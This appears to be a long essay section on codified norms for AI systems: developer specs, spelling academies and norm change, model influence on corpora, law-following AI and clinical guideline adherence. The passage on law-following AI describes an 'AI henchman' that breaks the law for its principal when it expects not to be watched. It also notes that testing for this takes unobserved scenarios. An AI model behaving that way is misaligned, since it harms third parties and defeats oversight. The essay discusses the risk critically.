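Some codified norms come from the companies that make the models, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which Kutasov and colleagues used in training, and OpenAI's Model Spec. The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's firmest rules above the instructions of businesses that build on its models, and those instructions above the user's.

Such a document has advantages over an unpublished reward model. Outsiders can read it, quote it against the company and compare it with what the model does. The developer also knows more than anyone else about how the model fails. But customers and the wider public have little say in the text, and knowing how to train models does not make the developer an expert on questions of language, such as the past tense of *hoppe*.

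The developer also writes the norm that binds it. Anthropic writes the constitution, trains Claude on it and assesses the result. If a provision becomes expensive to follow, the company can change it. In the case of bokmål, Språkrådet decides which forms are accepted and has no stake in selling Word. Microsoft can't change those rules when Word fails a test.

In Raz's terms, a company that can release itself from a rule at will is not under an authority. It is more like someone who has made a promise. The promise has some value because other people may rely on it and complain when the company breaks it. It would have more value if the company gave notice of changes, kept old versions public and let outsiders run the tests.

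System prompts are weaker still as norms, because companies often don't publish them. Hua and Raley interpret one system prompt, which a user extracted from Google's Gemini, as a style manual. It told the model to mirror the user's "tone, formality, energy, and humor". This is sensible in conversation, but a model that applied it to documents might draft a public notice in the style of a user's hurried message.

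For language, a developer can avoid most of these problems by referring to someone else's norm. Its document could name a default dictionary for the model to follow in each language and leave the dictionary's content to its publisher, so that each remaining decision is made by the party with the best claim to it.

| Decision | Who should make it | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| Which language or variety to write | the user, unless a duty settles it | knowledge of the text's purpose |
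| Which norm governs an organisation's texts | the law, or else the organisation | coordination among its writers and readers |
| Which forms that norm accepts | the academy, board or publisher responsible for it | expertise and coordination |
| How to write a variety without a standard | its speakers | representation |
| What the model does when nobody has chosen | the developer, in a published default | someone has to decide |

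The table gives governments a role in spelling through law and through the bodies they fund, but no authority over a model's political opinions.

Suppose a school in Valencia deploys an assistant from an American company. The school tells it to follow the Valencian academy's spelling, so the assistant writes *anglés*. A pupil writing to a cousin in Barcelona can ask for *anglès* instead, and the assistant should comply, because the school's rule covers schoolwork and not private letters. If the assistant keeps changing the word back, the pupil should be able to find out whether the cause is the academy's rule, the school's setting or the company's mistake, since each would need a different complaint.

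## How codified norms change and how a model keeps up

A school that tells its AI assistant to follow an academy's spelling must also specify which year's spelling. Norwegian pupils could write *svara* in 2004 but not in 2006, and the Spanish academy published a new dictionary in October 2026. A model learns mostly from text written under earlier rules, so it may follow a norm well but still be out of date. The size of the lag depends partly on how quickly published writing adopts a new rule.

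### How fast books follow a ruling

In *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language*, Amato, Lacasa and colleagues (2018) measured how norms changed for 2,541 spellings, verb forms and words in English and Spanish, using Google's word counts for about five million books from 1800 to 2008. They sorted the changes by the kind of authority behind them.

The Spanish academy had ruled on 23 of the spellings, in reforms of 1815, 1884, 1911 and 1954. The 1815 reform replaced *quando* ("when") with *cuando*. Another 900 were American spellings such as *center*, which dictionaries promoted without any official power. Nearly all the rest had changed without a ruling, including 1,571 Spanish verbs whose past subjunctive can end in *-ra* or *-se*, and 46 pairs such as *garbage* and *rubbish*.

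The model follows n(t), the new form's share of all uses of either form in year t. Where some writers stick to the old form, the share in the next year is

n(t+1) = (1 − c)(1 − γ) · n(t) + (1 − c) · γ · E

Here c is the probability that a writer is committed to the old form and always uses it. Any other writer follows the institution with probability γ, and otherwise chooses the new form with probability n(t), its current share of use. E, the institution's push towards the new form, is 1 if the institution promotes that form and ½ if it treats both forms equally.

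For the academy's rulings, the best fit is γ = 0.2 and c = 0.006, and the new form already had an average share of 0.42 in the year of the ruling. In the first year, the writers who copy the mix contribute 0.994 × 0.8 × 0.42, or 0.334. Those who follow the academy contribute 0.994 × 0.2 × 1, or 0.199. The new form's share therefore rises from 42 to 53 per cent. Repeating this step t times gives

n(t) = L − (L − n(0)) · Aᵗ, where A = (1 − c)(1 − γ) and L = (1 − c)γE / (1 − A)

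L is the level at which the share settles. It stays below 1 because committed writers never switch. The last three rows of the table follow from the fitted values.

| | Academy rulings | Dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Words studied | 23 | 900 |
| γ, following the institution | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| c, committed to the old form | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Share of the new form at the start | 42% | 50% |
| Share after ten years | 92% | 58% |
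| Share at which it settles | 97% | 87% |
| Time for half the remaining rise | 3 years | 30 years |

For the changes without a ruling, the fitted value of γ is at or near zero, and the committed writers favour the new form. The *-ra* ending rose from about 20 per cent of uses around 1800 to about 80 per cent two centuries later. In the fitted model, roughly one writer in 200 always used *-ra*, and these writers caused the rise.

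### How much of this is the academy's doing

The two columns count time from different events, so the figures don't show that an academy has ten times the influence of a dictionary. For the academy, year zero is the year of the ruling. For the dictionaries, it is the year in which the American spelling overtook the British one, and those years are scattered across two centuries. The 0.02 therefore describes how gradually American spellings spread, not how writers responded to any particular dictionary. *Behavior* overtook *behaviour* almost a century before *behaviors* overtook *behaviours*, even though a dictionary that recommends one recommends the other.

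The academy's 23 words also provide fewer than 23 independent cases. Thirteen come from the 1815 reform, and all of them replace a *q* with a *c*, so they are close to being one decision. Google's data for that reform cover only 59 books. Books also pass through editors and printers, so γ may largely measure how fast publishers change their house rules, and spelling in private letters could have changed much more slowly.

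The starting share of 42 per cent is a bigger problem, because a form at that level might have risen steeply without any ruling. New forms often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they near completion, and 42 per cent is in the fast stretch. The equation cannot represent this pattern, because with constant γ and c the share always rises fastest in year zero. It therefore attributes any rapid growth after a ruling to the academy. Amato and colleagues also studied only changes that succeeded, so their figures cannot show how often rulings fail.

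Another method answers part of this objection. *Self-contained Beta-with-Spikes Approximation for Inference Under a Wright-Fisher Model* (2023) treats competing spellings like competing genes, whose frequencies change through a steady bias and chance. It searches the counts for years when the bias changed. Writers' bias shifted at the time of the academy's reform for the old accented spellings of one-letter words, such as *á* ("to") and *ó* ("or"), but the method found no such break for *-ra* and *-se*. *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change* (2023) likewise recovered the dates of Spanish reforms from book counts. A trend already under way would not explain a sudden break in the year of a reform, so the academy probably influenced these spellings.

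The academy may have affected even the endings that Amato and colleagues class as unregulated. Shalom, Sigman and colleagues (2018), in *Fading of collective attention shapes the evolution of linguistic variants*, tracked the 40 most frequent verbs from 1750 and found that *-se* gained ground until about 1800 before its long decline. They attribute the gain to the academy's declaration that the two endings were interchangeable, made when *-ra* was already more common. In their model, the ruling drew attention to the less common form, but this attention faded, sooner for common verbs than for rare ones. They call this a conjecture, and they had no similar pair of forms without a ruling for comparison. If they are right, equal status can revive a declining variant for some decades but not save it, which would be a discouraging precedent for *hoppa*.

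### Grammarians rarely start a change

*Setting the standard* (Lismont, 2025), a Leiden University dissertation, compares what Dutch grammarians recommended between 1550 and 1850 with what people wrote. Grammarians rarely started a change, with two possible exceptions in the five case studies. One is the spelling *aa* for a long *a*, which grammarians adopted early but probably did not invent. In the other, a grammarian gave separate roles to *hen* and *hun*, two words for "them" that people already used interchangeably.

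Grammarians seem to have sped up changes more often. Nobody can know how fast a form would have spread without their recommendations, and Lismont presents this effect only as a possibility. It appeared where several grammarians explicitly recommended the same form, and more in spelling than in grammar. Recommendations that went against common practice usually failed. In 1657 Bolognino proposed *á* for the same long vowel, when everyone else wrote *ae* or *aa*, and it did not catch on.

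This conflicts less with the Spanish results than it appears to. Most Dutch grammarians had no institution behind them, while the Spanish academy was an official body. The academy's spellings were also well established before it ruled on them, so the Spanish results don't show that it can start a change either. Zsombok's newspaper study similarly found that official decisions on French terms worked only where writers already used the word. On this evidence, a ruling can settle a contest between existing forms within about ten years, but an institution that invents a form should expect much less success.

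### The German reform of 1996

In July 1996, Germany, Austria, Switzerland and several other countries agreed on new rules for German spelling. One change replaced *daß* ("that") with *dass*. The rules took effect in schools in August 1998. Until the end of July 2005, teachers were to mark the old spellings as outdated but not count them as errors.

Opponents fought the reform in the courts, at the ballot box and in print. In July 1998 the Federal Constitutional Court let it go ahead, noting that people outside schools did not have to follow it. That September, voters in the state of Schleswig-Holstein chose to keep the old spelling in their schools, and the state parliament overturned the result a year later. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a national newspaper, adopted the new rules in 1999, went back to the old ones in 2000 and returned to the reformed spelling in 2007.

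By then a new Council for German Orthography had revised the most disputed parts, and the revised rules took effect in August 2006. The table shows what happened to two common expressions in schools.

| Period | "that" | "I'm sorry" |
|---|---|---|
| until July 1998 | *daß* | *es tut mir leid* |
| August 1998 to July 2005 | *dass*, with *daß* tolerated | *es tut mir Leid*, with *leid* tolerated |
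| since August 2006 | *dass* | *es tut mir leid* |

In the year between the last two rows, the rules in force differed by state. Most German states made the undisputed parts of the reform binding in August 2005, but Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia waited for the revision.

Writers and newspapers accepted some parts of the reform and fought others. It succeeded with *dass* but failed with the capital letter in *Leid*, a difference that a single γ for "the institution" does not capture. A developer also cannot assume that the newer of two forms is correct, because a system that had learned "capital *Leid* replaced small *leid*" would have been right for only a few years.

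### The Spanish dictionary of October 2026

On 30 October 2026 the Spanish academy presented the 24th edition of its dictionary, the first new edition since 2014. It has 99,990 entries and about 209,000 senses. Academicians and linguists spent twelve years reviewing every entry, according to *La RAE presenta la 24ª edición del Diccionario, la primera nativa digital* (Viñas, 2026).

Some new words came from the academies of the Spanish-speaking countries, which proposed 1,570 words used only in particular countries, as Diario de Cultura's *Influencer, gordofobia y chepibe, entre las nuevas palabras del Diccionario* (2026) reports. Others came from a systematic revision of zoology and botany, in which specialists took part. Editors also changed existing entries to match documented use. La Nación's *Así se actualiza el “Diccionario de la lengua española”* (2026) gives the example of *invisible*,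 which can now also mean a person whom society ignores. Infosalus' *'IA', 'trans', 'AOVE', 'influencer', 'gordofobia', 'burrata', 'edadista' y 'QR'* (2026) lists *IA* ("AI") and *autocorrector* among the additions.

It is hard to establish how much the dictionary changed. El Nuevo Día's *El nuevo diccionario de la RAE incorpora cerca de 5,000 novedades* (2026) reports about 5,000 novelties, while Diario de Cultura counts more than 6,000 new entries. The academy released a sample of 226 new words but no complete list, so Iedra's *Lemario y novedades de la 24.ª edición del DLE* (2026), from a Spanish dictionary-search site, extracted all the headwords from the academy's website and compared them with the previous online version. It found 4,472 additions, 107 deletions and 112 headwords that had moved to another entry. The totals probably differ because they count different things, such as headwords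 or senses, and start from different versions.

By Iedra's count, 69 per cent of the new words are either names for the inhabitants of a place or words marked for particular countries. Few of these could have been added on frequency alone. *Ygatimiense*, for someone from a district in Paraguay, will never be common in a corpus of all Spanish, so someone has to propose it.

The new edition also gives frequency a larger role in ordering a word's senses. Until this edition, an entry with several parts of speech listed adjectives before nouns and masculine nouns before feminine ones. Under *grifo*, for example, "water tap" was the ninth sense, after a mythical animal. The dictionary now groups senses by meaning and orders them by how often people use them and how closely they are related (Iedra, 2026, quoting the academy's preface).

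The academy presents the edition as made without AI, and in a Europa Press (2026) headline its director calls it a work of human intelligence. That claim is about who wrote the dictionary, not about the texts the lexicographers searched for evidence. In the last four of the twelve years, people used chatbots to write or edit more and more of what they published.

### Old norms in the training text

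A model trained on this history has two problems. Its training text mixes the norms of many years, and the text stops at a *cutoff*, the date of the last material the developer collected.

Suppose a text collection has equal amounts from each of the past thirty years, and an academy made a successful ruling ten years ago. Under the fitted values for academy rulings, the new form accounts for a steady 42 per cent of uses before the ruling, then rises as the equation predicts to 92 per cent in the latest year. The average over the whole collection is only 54 per cent, so a model that copied the overall mix would write the outdated form almost half the time.

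Real models should do better than that, because text collected from the web is weighted towards recent years and a model can pick up signs of a text's date. It may learn that *daß* tends to appear in texts that mention typewriters and *dass* in texts that mention smartphones. But it then has to associate a request made today with the recent texts, and a user who writes in an old-fashioned style may well push it towards the older spelling.

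Some old norms remain common in text long after they are abolished. The academy's 1884 reform gave *guion* ("script" or "hyphen") an accent, making it *guión*. Its 2010 spelling rules, which also dropped the accent on the adverb *solo*, removed it. Books from more than a century therefore use the accented form, and a model that went by the number of examples would restore the accent.

The cutoff causes a different kind of error. Version 23.8.1 of the Spanish dictionary, from December 2025, gave *kanindeyuense* for people from the Paraguayan department of Canindeyú. According to Iedra, the October edition spells it *canindeyuense*. A model whose text ends in the summer of 2026 may mark the new official spelling as a mistake because it learned the old one. It cannot tell from its own knowledge that anything has changed. It can only learn that dictionaries change and that its copy may be old.

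The older norm is sometimes the right one. Amato and colleagues found that *quando* still appears occasionally in modern Spanish books, mostly in historical works and reprints of old texts. A historian who asks an assistant to tidy up a transcription of an 1810 letter wants to keep *quando*, not change it to *cuando*. The norm for a quotation is the one its author followed, so a model should leave the spelling alone unless the user asks for a modernised version.

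### When two norms are valid at once

Transition periods need a status that the four relations between a form and its norm do not quite cover. In a German school in 2003, *daß* was not an error, but it differed from a permitted variant like *hoppa* because teachers marked it as outdated and it was due to expire. A program that stored it simply as "permitted" would have kept accepting it after the deadline, while one that stored it as "rejected" would have corrected pupils who had done nothing wrong.

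During a transition, a model should by default write new texts by the new rules, because people will still be reading them after the old rules lapse. When editing, it should keep to the rules the writer has used, mention once when the old rules expire, and offer to convert the text. It should not mix the two sets, because a letter with *daß* in one paragraph and *dass* in the next looks careless under either.

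### Retraining, dated files and lookup

Developers have three main ways to keep a model current as norms change. They can train it on newer text, maintain a file that records each form's status with dates, or have the program check the official dictionary while the model writes.

| | Retraining | Dated norm file | Run-time lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay after a ruling | until the next model | until someone edits the file | almost none |
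| Earlier norms | blended together | stored separately | available only if the publisher keeps old versions |
| Transition periods | hard to teach from examples | stored as start and end dates | depends on what the entry says |
| Main weakness | old text stays in the data | needs constant upkeep | fails when the source changes its format |

Retraining is the weakest of the three methods for keeping up with changing norms. If a norm changed last month, almost no published text reflects the new version, and even an effective ruling takes years to become dominant in print. Developers can add corrected examples, but they would have to do this for every change, and older texts would still outnumber the new examples. Retraining is better suited to teaching general habits, such as checking the date of a norm and leaving old quotations as they are.

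Training a model on a codified norm already requires a lookup of accepted forms, and a dated norm file adds a few fields to it. For each form, the file lists the territory, the status, the first and last day of that status, and the decision that set it. *Daß* would have three rows for German schools: required until July 1998, tolerated until July 2005, and rejected after that, with a later date for Bavaria. A tester can then score the same answer under the rules of 2004 or today, and a developer can generate training examples that state the date.

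Academies could make such files easy to build, and some already do part of the work. The Spanish academy (RAE) numbers its online versions. RAE's *Los sinónimos y antónimos se incorporan al Diccionario de la lengua española* (2023) dates version 23.7 to 28 November 2023 and counts 4,381 changes in it. La Voz de Ibiza's *RAE adds ‘farlopa’, ‘mena’ and ‘braguetazo’ to the Dictionary* (2025) reports 330 new terms and meanings in version 23.8.1. But a developer who has a version number without a full list of changes knows only that something is different. Deletions are especially hard to interpret without the academy's help, because the word may have become an error, dropped out of use or moved to another entry.

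Run-time lookup avoids that work, because the program always retrieves the current entry. Google Search already uses the Spanish academy's dictionary this way. But the lookup code may itself need updating when the structure of the entries changes. Five days after the new Spanish edition appeared, Iedra was still showing version 23.8.1, because the academy had changed that structure and the site had to adapt its search. It finished by 10 November. Any program that had stored "*grifo*, sense 9" to refer to water taps would have broken too, perhaps without an error message, since a ninth sense may still exist and mean something else.

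Most products would do best to combine a dated file with lookup. Official spelling changes rarely and applies to nearly every sentence, so a dated file stored in the program is fast enough and easy to test. Technical terms change every month and each text uses only a few, so lookup suits them better. Either way, the assistant should be able to name the version it used. A pupil who loses a mark for *kanindeyuense* could then see that the program had followed last year's dictionary.

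### When models write the evidence

All three methods assume that the norm changes first and the model follows, but a model can also change the norm. If a model uses one form more often than others and people accept its drafts and corrections, that form becomes more common in the corpora that academies consult, and an academy may adjust the norm to match. Developers then train the next model on both the texts and the new norm.

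Parts of this loop are well documented. Juzek and Ward showed with medical abstracts that preference training can make a model overuse certain words. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Dmitry Kobak and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect in more than 15 million published abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They compared each word's frequency with what the trend before ChatGPT predicted, and found that words such as "delves" appeared much more often than predicted. From this excess, they estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5 per cent of the abstracts from 2024.

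The model-written text in those abstracts is enough to distort a corpus, but it doesn't show that people have changed how they write. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Hiromu Yakura and colleagues (2024) studied speech instead. They found that words typical of ChatGPT, including "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common in recorded academic talks and podcasts after its release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts drafted by a chatbot, though this is less likely in conversation.

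People can also resist the words that AI models favour. Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" became rarer in scientific abstracts soon after commentators in early 2024 pointed it out as a sign of AI writing. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising. Readers start to avoid an odd word once they notice it, but hardly anyone would notice a common word being used too often. The choice of *hoppet* over *hoppa* is similarly hard to notice, because no reader will suspect that a text is AI-written from its most common verb ending.

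The equation for norm change gives a rough estimate of the speed. A system that always writes *hoppet* behaves like a committed writer. If such systems produce a tenth of all new text and everyone else copies the current mix, the share of *hoppa* falls by a tenth each year, from an initial 20 per cent to 7 per cent in ten years. Human writers have habits and do not simply copy what they read, so the real decline would probably be slower. Correction programs could make it faster, since they also change what other writers produce.

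The last link, from corpus to norm, is the least certain. No academy is known to have changed a rule because of AI-written text, but several formally take usage into account. The Danish council may change a spelling to reflect how competent writers write, and the Spanish academy now orders senses partly by frequency. The Spanish academy's observatory for unlisted words could pick up a word coined by a chatbot as easily as one coined by a person. In Norway, Helset and Guttu have already used frequencies to argue that the norm should move towards the traditional forms. Helset's texts end in 2013, so chatbots did not affect his counts, though older correction programs may have. A repeat with texts from 2026 could not rule out the influence of chatbots.

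The simplest way for an academy to protect itself is to sort its evidence by date. Text from before November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, provides a baseline free of chatbot influence. If use of a permitted variant was stable until then and has fallen steeply since, the academy has reason to examine the software before changing the norm. Handwritten exams and recordings of ordinary conversation would supply newer evidence, although the study of podcasts suggests that even speech is no longer entirely independent of chatbots. A lexicographer can also check that several people used a new word before any model could have supplied it.

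Academies could also decide never to withdraw a variant solely because its frequency dropped after 2022. They would need another reason, such as evidence that readers no longer understand the form. Keeping an unused variant in the dictionary harms nobody, but removing one that software had steered writers away from would turn its default into a rule.

The more reliable remedy is up to developers, because separating human text from machine text gets harder every year. If a model keeps the variant that the writer chose, and training has not penalised the rarer form, its output adds little to the narrowing and the corpora stay usable. Developers can check this with the retention tests used for correction programs. They also have data on how often their software suggests replacing *hoppa* and how often writers accept, which no academy can collect. If they published those two figures for each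 permitted variant, Språkrådet could estimate how much of a variant's decline came from writers and how much from the software.

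## Law, medicine and ethics compared with language

If writing software drives *hoppa* out of Norwegian, writers lose a permitted variant, but nobody is injured, and the council can keep listing the form for anyone who wants it back. A model that follows a bad medical rule, or helps an official carry out a cruel law, can do damage that revising the rule or law later won't undo. How far the case for codified norms applies to law, medicine and ethics depends on why people should follow the norm.

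### When agreement is a reason

A spelling is largely arbitrary. Norwegians could write *tics* or *tiks*, and what matters most is that readers recognise the word. Suppose a writer gains v when the reader expects the form used, and a share p of readers expect form A. Let a and b be any merits the two forms have apart from this, such as being easier to learn. A is then the better choice when

v × p + a > v × (1 − p) + b, which is the same as v × (2p − 1) > b − a

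If v is 1 and p is 0.9, the left side is 0.8, so a rival spelling that is better by only 0.1 is not worth using alone. An institution can give people a reason to write A just by leading readers to expect it.

Doctors gain little from prescribing the same dose as other doctors, but one dose can be far better than another. If dose B is better than dose A by 50, A is the wrong dose even if every doctor in the country prescribes it.

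Agreement among doctors still matters as evidence that a treatment works, since they may agree because they have read the same good trials. A medical recommendation therefore depends more on the reasons behind it than a spelling rule does. Spanish writers had to put the accent on *éste* even though the academy's phonetic argument for it was wrong. If the main trial behind a treatment turns out to be fabricated, the recommendation loses most of its force immediately, even before a committee meets to withdraw it.

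Moral rules can be wrong in the same way, but a clinical trial can't settle whether they are. Slavery was legal in many countries and widely accepted by their lawmakers, but that did not justify it. Laws vary in how arbitrary they are: which side of the road to drive on is as arbitrary as a spelling, the ban on murder is not arbitrary, and a tax rate lies somewhere in between.

A model also needs to be more certain when an error would do more harm. Being 95 per cent sure that a spelling is official is enough for most letters, but not enough to call a dose safe. Institutions also differ in their powers, since the Spanish academy can only advise most writers, while a court can send people to prison. Punishment gives people a reason to obey a rule whether or not it is a good one, so their obedience is weak evidence that they accept it.

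### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that AI agents should obey a broad set of laws. They have in mind systems that carry out tasks on a computer, such as moving money or writing software, as competently as human experts. A law-following agent would be loyal to the person it works for but refuse to break the law for them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an outside assessment, traces this to an old principle of agency law. Human agents keep their own duty to obey the law, so an employer cannot profit by getting someone else to do the harm.

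The alternative they fear is an "AI henchman", a loyal agent that weighs legal penalties like any other downside. It breaks the law when doing so serves its principal and it expects to get away with it. A henchman would still avoid most crimes that are easy to trace, so its ordinary record could look excellent. As with spelling, good output alone proves little, so testers would have to create situations where breaking the law would help the principal and nobody seems to be watching.

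Under the proposal, an agent has to find the laws that apply, reason about them, keep track of changes and consult lawyers in hard cases. O'Keefe and colleagues would make the agent itself a "legal actor" with legal duties but no rights. They don't require it to obey every law, and they give much more weight to core criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of compensation for harm) than to rules about jaywalking.

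O'Keefe and colleagues' case for law-following AI agents is strongest for government use. People harmed by officials often can't sue successfully, because immunity rules protect the state and its staff, and the threat of prison doesn't deter an AI agent. The researchers therefore want agents to pass a test of law-following before a government may use them. They are unsure how much advance testing is justified for private companies.

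They prefer law to values chosen by the developer because, in a republic, law has more legitimacy than any other single source. They cite Google's Gemini image generator, which in 2024 portrayed German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse after Google tried to make its pictures more varied. Unlike ethics, law also has recognised sources and courts that settle disputes.

In the discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, an early online essay on the idea, a commenter objected that an AI that follows human preferences will already obey any law that is obviously good in all circumstances. That would be true if the AI followed everyone's considered preferences. But an agent that works for an extortionist follows the extortionist's preferences, and the proposal is meant for this case.

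#### Looking up the law

A program can look up the current entry for *svara* in a dictionary, but often nobody can look up whether a planned business deal is fraudulent, because a court will decide that only afterwards. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the agent predict how a court would rule. The prediction must leave out the chance of bribing the judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon, since these affect who wins but not whether the act was legal. Some questions about government power never reach a court, so the agent would have no ruling to predict.

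Prediction would also give judges unusual power. If one judge's ruling changed the behaviour of every law-following agent overnight, that judge's eccentricities would spread across the economy. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country should hear such disputes first.

Even an agent that always knew the law should probably not obey it perfectly. Språkrådet's demand that a checker never mark a permitted form is hard to meet, but a checker that met it would do no harm. Legislators, by contrast, often write rules that they expect officials to enforce only in part. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, give the example of EU data protection law, where automatic compliance could give force to rules that authorities rarely enforce and that legislators never meant to apply so aggressively.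 Somebody also has to decide whether the agent should go by the words of a statute or by its purpose before it can follow the law at all.

#### Conflicting jurisdictions

The territory a text is meant for usually determines which language norm applies, but an AI agent's action can fall under several legal systems at once. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists the places whose law might apply: where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is based, and where the people it affects live. It is unclear whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose among these legal systems.

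Suppose a user in New York asks an agent to record a call with a supplier in California. New York requires only one participant's consent, while California requires everyone's if the call is confidential. The agent can satisfy both laws by getting the supplier's consent first. Following the stricter rule works in many such cases, but it fails when one country orders a company to hand over records that another forbids it to disclose. The agent should then stop and pass the decision to a person who can be held accountable for it.

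Kolt and colleagues suggest giving AI systems location data, any contract that names the governing law, and databases of each jurisdiction's law to consult as they work. A system may retrieve the wrong law, just as it may retrieve the wrong term entry when those are supplied at run time. A test of legal compliance would also have to state the jurisdiction.

#### Unjust laws

Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder, such as a tax law that mainly harms a minority too weak to change it by voting. A system that picked which laws to follow could undermine the equal application of law, and with it the rule of law. They mention international human rights law as a possible standard for judging national laws, and they treat legal compliance as a minimum, with other ethical requirements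 on top.

Separating what a law forbids from what it commands removes much of the difficulty. A law against fraud requires an agent to refrain from acting, and an agent that refrains too often is mainly a nuisance. A law that orders officials to list the members of an ethnic group requires action. An agent can obey the first law and decline to carry out the second without breaking any law on its own moral judgement, provided it refuses openly and leaves the matter to people.

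Where the law forbids helping people who are fleeing persecution, an agent that obeys it contributes to the wrong done to them. O'Keefe and colleagues allow agents to reason morally as well as legally, but they offer no rule for such conflicts. The spelling cases don't provide one either, because a bad spelling rule never forces anyone to choose between obeying it and keeping another person safe.

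### Training a model on a regulation

*Tuning LLM-Based Advisors for the Common Good* (Mauri, Sargsyan and Damiani, University of Milan, 2025) describes an attempt to train a model directly on a regulation. The argument starts with a recruiter who uses AI to rank network engineers and compares two lists, one of which gives a woman a bonus for diversity. Even if told to consider diversity, the recruiter may prefer the other list because its candidates seem likely to be productive sooner. A reward model trained on these choices would learn the recruiter's interest. Mauri and colleagues argue that where society has already settled a question by regulation, models should be aligned to that regulation.

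Researchers took EU rules on gender parity in hiring as their norm and used direct preference optimisation to train two versions of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One version learned from regulations and official recommendations, and the other from "legends", fictional success stories that a language model had written from the same principles. In one legend, a logistics company adopts hiring practices that comply with EU rules and improves its staff retention and reputation by 20 per cent.

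To test the models, Mauri and colleagues rewrote eight tasks from GLUE, a set of English comprehension tests. A task about whether a sentence is grammatical became one about whether it contains a gender stereotype, and a task about logical implication became one about whether a described practice complies with the rules. Another language model acted as judge.

Both trained versions beat the original model on several tasks. Their average accuracy was between 89 and 93 per cent, with perfect scores on some tasks. The version trained on regulations did better at recognising compliance, while the one trained on legends did better at judging whether two texts expressed the same principle.

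These results show that a model can learn to classify statements by a regulation, but not that it gives employers lawful advice, which is harder when the lawful choice costs money. Mauri and colleagues say their benchmark is no substitute for evaluating compliance. They do not state how many training examples they used or how they built the pairs of better and worse answers that the method needs. They also did not train a model on human ratings for comparison. Instead they cite an earlier OpenAI model that people preferred to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons, but a win rate against another model is not comparable to a share of correct answers.

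EU law may not support the bonus in the recruiter example. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1995 that public employers could not automatically prefer women who were as well qualified as men, and it later accepted such a preference only where the employer also considers each candidate individually. A developer who trained a model to add a fixed bonus would be teaching it a misreading of the norm. It takes a lawyer to catch this mistake, whereas anyone with a dictionary could catch a similar one about *hoppa*.

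The legends may also teach models the wrong reason for obeying rules. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on fiction too, but their stories portrayed AI systems behaving well. The legend about the logistics company teaches that obeying the rule against discrimination benefits the company. A model that learns this would obey for the sake of the benefit, and it may drop the rule as soon as a user shows that discrimination would be cheaper.

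### Clinical guidelines

Medical bodies base clinical guidelines on trials and expert judgement, and researchers often test whether language models repeat those guidelines correctly. *Guideline adherence and expert-rated potential safety concerns in AI-generated dietary advice* tested four models' dietary advice for people with cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver). Three reviewers scored 36 answers from each model on a scale where 7 meant full adherence.

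| Model | Mean score | Answers that got 7 from all three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7.00 | 36 of 36 |
| Claude | 6.97 | 35 of 36 |
| DeepSeek | 6.94 | 31 of 36 |
| Qwen | 6.44 | 23 of 36 |

These are very good results, though a model that fails up to 8 per cent of the time could plausibly give 36 perfect answers. Results also vary by field. *Oropharyngeal cancer management in the era of artificial intelligence for optimal decision-making* (Ferrari de Castro and colleagues) found 75 per cent agreement with guidelines for a type of throat cancer, even with optimised questions.

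A single adherence score doesn't show whether a model errs more towards false positives or false negatives. In *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?*, Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu (2026) tested models on a treatment that preserves living tissue inside a damaged tooth. Accuracy was high, but the balance between the two kinds of error varied by model and prompt. Telling a model to answer as a professional sometimes made its errors worse.

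A spelling test can count all errors equally without misleading anyone much, but a medical test can't, because some medical errors do far more harm than others. Suppose two models each make ten errors in a hundred questions, and that wrongly recommending a treatment does 1 unit of harm while wrongly withholding it does 10. If the first model wrongly recommends treatment eight times and wrongly withholds it twice, its errors do 8 × 1 + 2 × 10 = 28 units of harm. If the second model has those numbers reversed, its errors do 82.

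Models can follow guidelines more closely than professionals do. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, which used cases written in Kenya, raters gave clinicians an average of 2.86 for alignment with guidelines and the models between 4.25 and 4.72. The models' answers were also clearer, which may have helped their scores. Written cases also don't show who would treat real patients better.

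All of these tests measure conformity to a guideline, so they can't show whether the guideline is right. *Assessing Guideline Knowledge Alignment of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used the 38 recommendations of an international guideline on laser eye surgery as the gold standard for two recent models. Under such a standard, a model that departed from the guideline for good reason, such as a newer trial, would risk losing marks.

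#### When patients or guideline bodies disagree

Guidelines for cirrhosis commonly advise a late-evening snack because a damaged liver stores too little energy for the night. A patient who feels sick after eating late might decide to stop. A model that repeats the advice follows the guideline but does not help this patient. It should explain once what the snack is for and how skipping it may be harmful, suggest something easier to eat or an earlier time, and then help with the diet the patient has chosen.

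In a school essay, the pupil's duty to the examiner comes before the pupil's own wishes. But patients owe no one a duty to follow a medical guideline, and the law of informed consent lets competent adults refuse even life-saving treatment. The guideline governs the advice, which has to be accurate, and the patient decides whether to follow it. A model should not change its account of the risks to suit the patient, because a patient's preference can't make an unsafe dose safe.

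Guideline bodies also disagree with each other. Since 2017 the main American heart guidelines have defined high blood pressure as 130/80 or more, while the European ones have kept the threshold at 140/90, so a reading of 135/85 is high under the American guidelines but not the European ones.

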